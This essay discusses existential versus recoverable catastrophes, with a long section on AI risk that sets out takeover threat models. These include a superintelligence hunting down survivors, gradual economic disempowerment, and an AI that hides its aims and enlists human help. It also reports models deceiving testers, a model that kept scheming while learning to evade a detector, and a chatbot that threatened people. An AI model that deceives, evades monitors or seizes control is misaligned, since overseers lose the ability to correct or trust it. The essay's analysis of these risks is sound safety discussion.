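The argument is weakest where a regime lasts until the end of the universe. Arepo concedes that such a regime couldn't count as premature extinction, but doubts that Ord thinks it plausible and says the case concerns the quality of the future, which deserves a separate discussion. But a permanent tyranny could be as great a loss as extinction, and anyone comparing the two would have to discuss them together, though separating them may be tidier.

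Greaves describes a catastrophe that could be as great a loss as extinction even though humanity recovers completely. A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all. They outnumber everyone we expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal after the sadist dies. Greaves still includes "permanent" in her preferred definition, on the grounds that the realistic cases all involve lasting losses. Used this way, permanence is a good practical sign that a loss is enormous, and the size of the loss is what makes it so bad.

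### The best case for a sharp line

Extinction, at least, is irreversible for practical purposes. Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity, but this is too unlikely to matter for planning. In expected value, no chance of recovery is only slightly worse than a 1% chance. But survivors with a 1% chance can work to improve it, which is impossible after extinction.

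Bostrom gave a broader defence in reply to Beckstead. Under his rule of thumb, maxipok, people acting out of impartial concern for humanity should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the enormous size of the future is a reason to care about anything that permanently affects it. He called such effects trajectory changes. The US Constitution was one, because the framers could easily have written a different document and it is now hard to alter. Edison's light bulb was much less of one, because somebody else would soon have invented it. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but smaller ones might be easier to bring about.

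Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to compare preventing extinction with improving the values that guide humanity. He treats the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how well humanity is doing at each moment. The value of any change is then the area between the old curve and the new one. Some writers now use "trajectory change" more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, for example, excludes improvements that come from preventing an existential catastrophe.

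Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and helps no one. He thought existential risk a useful concept because likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Extinction is clearly in the bad group, and many reasonably good civilizations might move towards the best possible path over time. But he conceded that if futures vary continuously in quality, the concept becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices".

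If he is right that final outcomes fall into two groups, there would be a sharp line between those outcomes, but not between the disasters that lead to them. A collapse would be bad to the extent that it made the nearly worthless outcomes more likely, whether by 5%, 49% or 51%. This division would support maxipok, because there would be little to improve except the odds of ending up in the good group.

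### MacAskill and Assadi's formula

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that futures don't divide this way and that maxipok can therefore recommend doing harm. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which people simply waste the time or money they could have spent on *x*. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and P_b is that probability under the baseline. K_x and K_b are the expected value of the future in each case, given that no existential catastrophe happens. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the action's effect is

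(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if humanity avoids catastrophe.

In their main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. With K_b set to 1 and other existential risks ignored, P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the net effect is −0.04, or a loss of about 4% of the future's value. Someone following Maxipok would still create the government, but it would be worth creating only if it made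 the future less than 1% worse.

The problem is worst near the threshold. If α is 50%, a government that permanently destroyed 49% of the future would still be an OK outcome, so maxipok would favour it as a way to remove the 1% risk. Maxipok would reject a government that destroyed 51%, because that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Do likely futures form two clusters?

MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for thinking that likely futures are either excellent or nearly worthless. One, which Bostrom gave, is convergence. An argument for it is that people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth, so a very rich society would devote most of its resources to doing good even if its people cared about this only weakly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people could spend almost any amount of wealth on some selfish wishes, such as living as long as possible or collecting resources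 the way others collect stamps. People with moral aims may also have the wrong ones and build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. These examples make convergence doubtful, but they don't rule out that futures cluster at the two extremes. If a dictator who ignored morality produced almost nothing of value, that future would belong to the nearly worthless cluster.

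Value might also have a ceiling low enough that most surviving civilizations would come close to it. A hundred billion free and happy people living on an unspoilt Earth might already be close to the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi think such a limit is intuitive for good futures but not for bad ones, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse. If value has no floor, terrible futures could differ enormously from one another, and making them less terrible could matter more than anything maxipok recommends. This reply seems only partly successful to me, because it works against a view on which value has a ceiling but no floor, but someone willing to accept both limits could resist it.

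MacAskill and Assadi are least sure about the idea that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, and they remain agnostic about it. If it is true, any civilization that missed those uses would be almost worthless by comparison. In its favor, Bertrand Russell wrote that he would have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too.

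Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. If groups pursuing those uses held 30% of the resources, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, and a small change in their share would change the total. This is their best argument, because it allows for middling futures whichever theory of value is correct. It is weaker if there are very many independent groups, because their differences might then average out, leaving most surviving futures about equally good and hard to improve.

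MacAskill and Assadi finally argue that if we are unsure whether futures form two clusters, averaging over the possibilities gives some futures an expected value between the two. The world government example shows how confident we would need to be to follow maxipok. Suppose society has a chance *c* of eventually converging on the best arrangement and undoing the 5% loss. The government then gains 1% with probability *c* and loses 4% otherwise, so it is worth having only if *c* is above 80%. But a future that converged on the best arrangement would presumably be better than one that didn't. If it were ten times as good, preserving it would matter ten times as much, and *c* would only need to be above about 29%. MacAskill and Assadi recognize that higher stakes could restore the case for two clusters. They reply mainly by questioning comparisons between moral theories, but this comparison can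 be made within a single theory.

Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the effects of dictatorships would then fade too, so only the end of civilization would matter, and the right rule would instead be to maximize the chance of survival. They also doubt that effects fade this way. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, whether through AI-enforced institutions or through a division of space among owners who could defend their shares indefinitely.

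### A principle or a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. In their precise version, whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They suggest 90% of the maximum possible impact for "near-best" and 88% for "close to near-best". Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and Arepo quotes him while complaining that people have come to treat it as more than that. A single counterexample, such as a world government, can refute a universal principle, but a rule of thumb that sometimes gives bad advice can still be worth using if it does better than the alternatives people would actually use.

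Its defenders also don't have to assume that every future is either excellent or worthless. They could claim that most lock-ins that keep humanity from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of the value, and so already count as existential catastrophes. Rival governments might also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last.

The formula shows how much room there is for each improvement. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which presents a similar two-factor model by MacAskill, cites Ord's estimate of a 16% existential risk this century. Removing all of that risk would raise the expected value of the future by about 19%, by raising P from 0.84 to 1. If surviving civilizations would otherwise achieve only half of what they could, raising K to its maximum would double the expected value. But Beckstead warned that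 a bigger problem isn't necessarily a better one to work on, and thought small trajectory changes were especially hard to predict. He favoured broad measures such as better education, science and political systems, while Bostrom pointed out that maxipok also allows indirect methods.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That is still a cut-off on a continuous scale, but it is 500 times lower than a 50% threshold for existential catastrophe.

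## What the distinction changes in AI risk

Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI could each kill billions of people. Some researchers rank AI above the other two because they expect it to leave fewer survivors, with less chance to rebuild. Beckstead quotes this argument from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser thought enough people would survive most nuclear wars or plagues to preserve the species, some of them in stocked bunkers. But he argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could "intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" who threatened its goals.

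A hostile AI would remove the main reason for optimism about survival, which was that scattered groups were unlikely to all die out. It could search for every group at once, whereas a virus can miss an isolated island and a nuclear winter ends after some years whatever the survivors do. It would also have a reason to stop survivors from rebuilding, since they might switch it off or build a rival. But Muehlhauser's argument is about how bad such an AI would be, and doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one.

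Beckstead's case for taking smaller catastrophes as seriously as extinction relied on their being far more common, but in a 2015 essay he suggested that AI might be an exception. He thought a powerful agent with the wrong values might be about as likely to cause extinction as misuse of AI was to cause a lesser catastrophe. He was unsure of this, and in the same essay he called misuse "arguably more likely".

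### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Arepo points out that Ord presumably doesn't think nuclear catastrophes are orders of magnitude less likely than AI catastrophes. If so, most of the gap must come from differences in humanity's chance of recovering afterwards.

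Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century is 10%. Ord's figure then implies that only one such war in 100 would destroy humanity's potential. If every such war caused a collapse, MacAskill's 95% chance of recovery would imply five in 100, and the existential risk from nuclear war would be 1 in 200. AI would still be the larger risk, but by a factor of 20 instead of 100.

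In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his estimates and said that none had "moved that far". He had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so only a large change would show. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely growth of nuclear arsenals. His 2020 figure for that risk was low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from the existing arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how a nuclear war could end civilization for good. Larger arsenals might weaken that reason.

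He thought developments in AI were mixed. Companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to act, and language models seemed less threatening than the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020 because they weren't inherently built to pursue goals. By November 2025 he was less reassured. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task, had made language models more like agents again, and that researchers had caught some of them trying to deceive their testers. He thought the case for AI risk was less speculative than in 2020, but said some bright people in the field still considered it overblown.

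Other estimates are much higher. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. There is no record of past cases to check either number against.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction and described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

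Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland. Pathogens are a plausible extinction threat. A single pathogen would leave survivors even if it were extremely deadly, but a combination of several could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then still have to kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

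Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. These gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, hide what it was doing, persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society began to collapse.

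That last requirement strongly affects whether people could recover. An AI that still depended on people to run its power stations would cripple itself by causing a collapse, and the survivors could rebuild without it. But it could avoid a collapse by keeping people alive and working under its control until it could replace them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to the study that once people have lost control they will probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

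This reply assumes that the AI's control would be secure from the start, whereas people might have a fair chance of regaining control while the AI still needed them. Still, the reply exposes a limit of RAND's question. Vermeer's team considered only human extinction, but a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

### Deaths and permanence

Ord described four main dangers in the 2025 interview: an AI takes over, a person takes over with AI's help, someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, or humanity gradually loses power. For each danger, how many people would die is a separate question from whether anyone could undo the result.

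| | Humanity can recover | Humanity can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Few deaths | An AI-backed dictatorship that falls after ten years | A permanent AI-backed dictatorship, or permanent loss of control to AI |
| Billions of deaths | An AI-assisted pandemic, after which survivors rebuild | Extinction, or a pandemic after which survivors never rebuild |

AI makes recovery harder in only some of the catastrophes it could help cause. An AI that helped a terrorist with an undergraduate knowledge of biology make a virus might only have answered scientific questions. Once released, the virus would behave like any other, and survivors would face the same task as after any pandemic of that size. A takeover is different because whoever holds power afterwards can resist attempts to undo it.

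This applies to human rulers as well as to AI. Ord imagines a leader with armies of drones loyal only to them, or the head of an AI company asking a superintelligent system how to seize power. Dictators have so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders and who outlive them. Ord adds that an AI that could take over by itself could also do so on someone's instructions, so the two dangers are closely connected.

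Human survival alone wouldn't make an AI takeover recoverable. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas.

The gradual route needs no takeover. In the version Ord thinks about most, AI systems earn their own income and compete with people for work. People may get richer, but the AI systems get richer faster, until they hold most of the money and then most of the power. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. After about 22 years the AI systems own half of everything, although people are nearly three times as rich as they were at the start.

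These growth rates are invented, but they show why people might not resist until late. In the early years, a government could tax the AI systems or forbid them to own property. Later, it might depend on them for revenue and defence. The chance of recovery would fall a little each year, and humanity could pass any threshold for an existential catastrophe without an identifiable event.

### Learning from smaller disasters

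People made cars safer by learning from accidents, which did limited harm. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarizes Ord's worry that society might not be able to learn this way with AI. If AI sped up AI research so much that five years of progress happened in one, development might skip the moderately dangerous systems whose failures would otherwise have led to regulation.

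Even if smaller disasters did come first, Beckstead doubts they would help much, because the lessons people draw are too specific. People still cite the 1918 flu when they argue for better preparation against pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also thinks a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would be an enormous loss to suffer in exchange for a warning about one more danger of the same type.

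His example is partly encouraging for AI, since the flu at least served as a warning about later pandemics. But AI poses several dangers that have little in common. After an AI-assisted pandemic, governments would probably tighten controls on laboratories and on what AI systems tell people about viruses, but those controls would do little about an AI that was deceiving its developers.

People may not learn even the narrow lesson. Ord says that many biosecurity experts expected Covid to bring a burst of spending followed by neglect. The burst never came, and spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. People united against the virus for only a few months, then divided along national and political lines.

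AI has produced small warnings of its own. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened a journalist and an AI ethics researcher. Microsoft suppressed the behaviour, and its challenge to Google's search business led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and put new models into products immediately. Later that year, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each founded a safety institute. Ord attributes much of this government action to public access to impressive systems and warnings from leading researchers. His account is more hopeful than Beckstead's argument because it suggests that a convincing demonstration can sometimes prompt action without a disaster.

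Learning by trial and error also requires people to notice the errors. In the 2025 interview, Ord described an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a model out of scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals. By the end, their detector could find no scheming, but the model was still doing it and had learned only to avoid getting caught. A company that corrected every small failure this way could build an excellent safety record while its systems became more dangerous.

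A recoverable disaster could make an unrecoverable one more likely. Beckstead thinks a superintelligence would be significantly more likely to be misaligned if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists built it in an open society. So even people who care only about AI takeover have some reason to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics.

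### What to work on

Priorities depend on whether one counts deaths or the loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction and a 10% chance that an AI-assisted pandemic kills 800 million people. Each risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Wiblin reports Ord saying that the expected toll in the extinction case would exceed that of the Second World War. Someone who counts only people alive today should care about both risks equally. But if one such pandemic in 100 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the pandemic risk lowers the future's expected value by 0.1%, while the extinction risk lowers it by 1%. Someone who gives future lives full weight should then treat the extinction risk as about ten times as important.

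Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence to prevent an AI takeover. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because under a moratorium, development would resume only if society found a compelling reason to lift it. Governments can lift a moratorium later but may be unable to get rid of a superintelligence. However, a moratorium could backfire if computing power kept accumulating and many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race once it ended.

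Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. One could reply that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction is permanent. But people who would die before a new medicine arrived would permanently lose the chance to benefit from it.

Work on resilience is less controversial. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Ord is hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in waste water or airport air, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms. He is also hopeful about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These measures would work against a virus whether or not AI had helped to design it, and they would deprive a hostile AI of some of its weapons. Food stores and manuals for rebuilding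 would be much less useful against an AI that hunted survivors.

A third option is to influence what becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest requiring governments to renew major treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings, temporarily banning the settlement of space, and preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AI. In a 2026 podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Rodriguez and her guest discuss a plan to slow AI down, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. If people's power depends partly on others needing their labour, the process might be hard to reverse in practice even if the law allowed it.

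These aims can conflict. Ord warns that some attempts to solve one AI problem make others worse. For example, putting a few trusted people in charge of the most capable systems might keep those systems away from terrorists, but would make it easier for those few people to seize power.

It might seem that AI will arrive so soon that nobody needs to plan for recovery from other disasters. Arepo accepts this conclusion only if three claims are true:

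1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will arrive in not much more than a decade.
2. If it goes wrong, it will drive humanity extinct.
3. If it goes well, it will solve all our other problems.

If AGI takes longer to arrive, a nuclear war or pandemic may happen first. If AGI merely causes a collapse, perhaps by triggering a nuclear launch, people will need to recover. And if it goes well but mostly speeds up life, the other dangers will remain and may arrive faster.

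Arepo's first claim is far from certain. Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80% confidence interval runs from about three years away to more than a century away. The second claim seems too narrow, because a permanent loss of control would make plans for recovery just as useless as extinction would. Someone who gives each of the three claims an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 51% chance that all three are true.

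Arepo's model also supports faster technological progress, possibly even if it adds some risk, which many people worried about AI oppose. On the model's most hopeful assumptions, humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse for another 40 years. Halving that time would raise the chance of getting through without a collapse from 96% to 98%, so speeding up would be worthwhile only if it added less than about a 2% risk of an AI takeover. If the yearly risk is 1.6%, halving the time raises the chance from 52% to 72%, and the break-even point is about 28%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI lies between the two. Both break-even points are too high, however, because survivors of a collapse might get another chance, while people under a permanent AI takeover wouldn't.

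### Where the law draws the line

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". Its wider category, global catastrophic risk, covers events that could significantly harm civilization or set it back. The assessment RAND (2024) produced under the Act covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

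The Act's "existential risk" is therefore what philosophers would call extinction risk, and it leaves out permanent dictatorship. The wider category, global catastrophic risk, might include a dictatorship as a setback to civilization. But an AI that took control without bloodshed and kept factories running and technology advancing would not fit easily under either definition.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered 10 million deaths clearly enough for a global catastrophe, which is 200,000 times as many. A low threshold is useful because it covers incidents from which people could still learn. But it puts an attack that kills 60 people in the same category as human extinction, and it might never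 cover gradual disempowerment, which needn't involve any deaths or any single incident.

Lawmakers still have good reasons to use such thresholds. A court can count deaths and estimate damage, but nobody could prove that a loss was permanent until it was too late to act. To catch a loss of control that killed no one, a law would have to rely on signs that appear before any measurable damage, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or a few people gaining sole command of the most capable systems.
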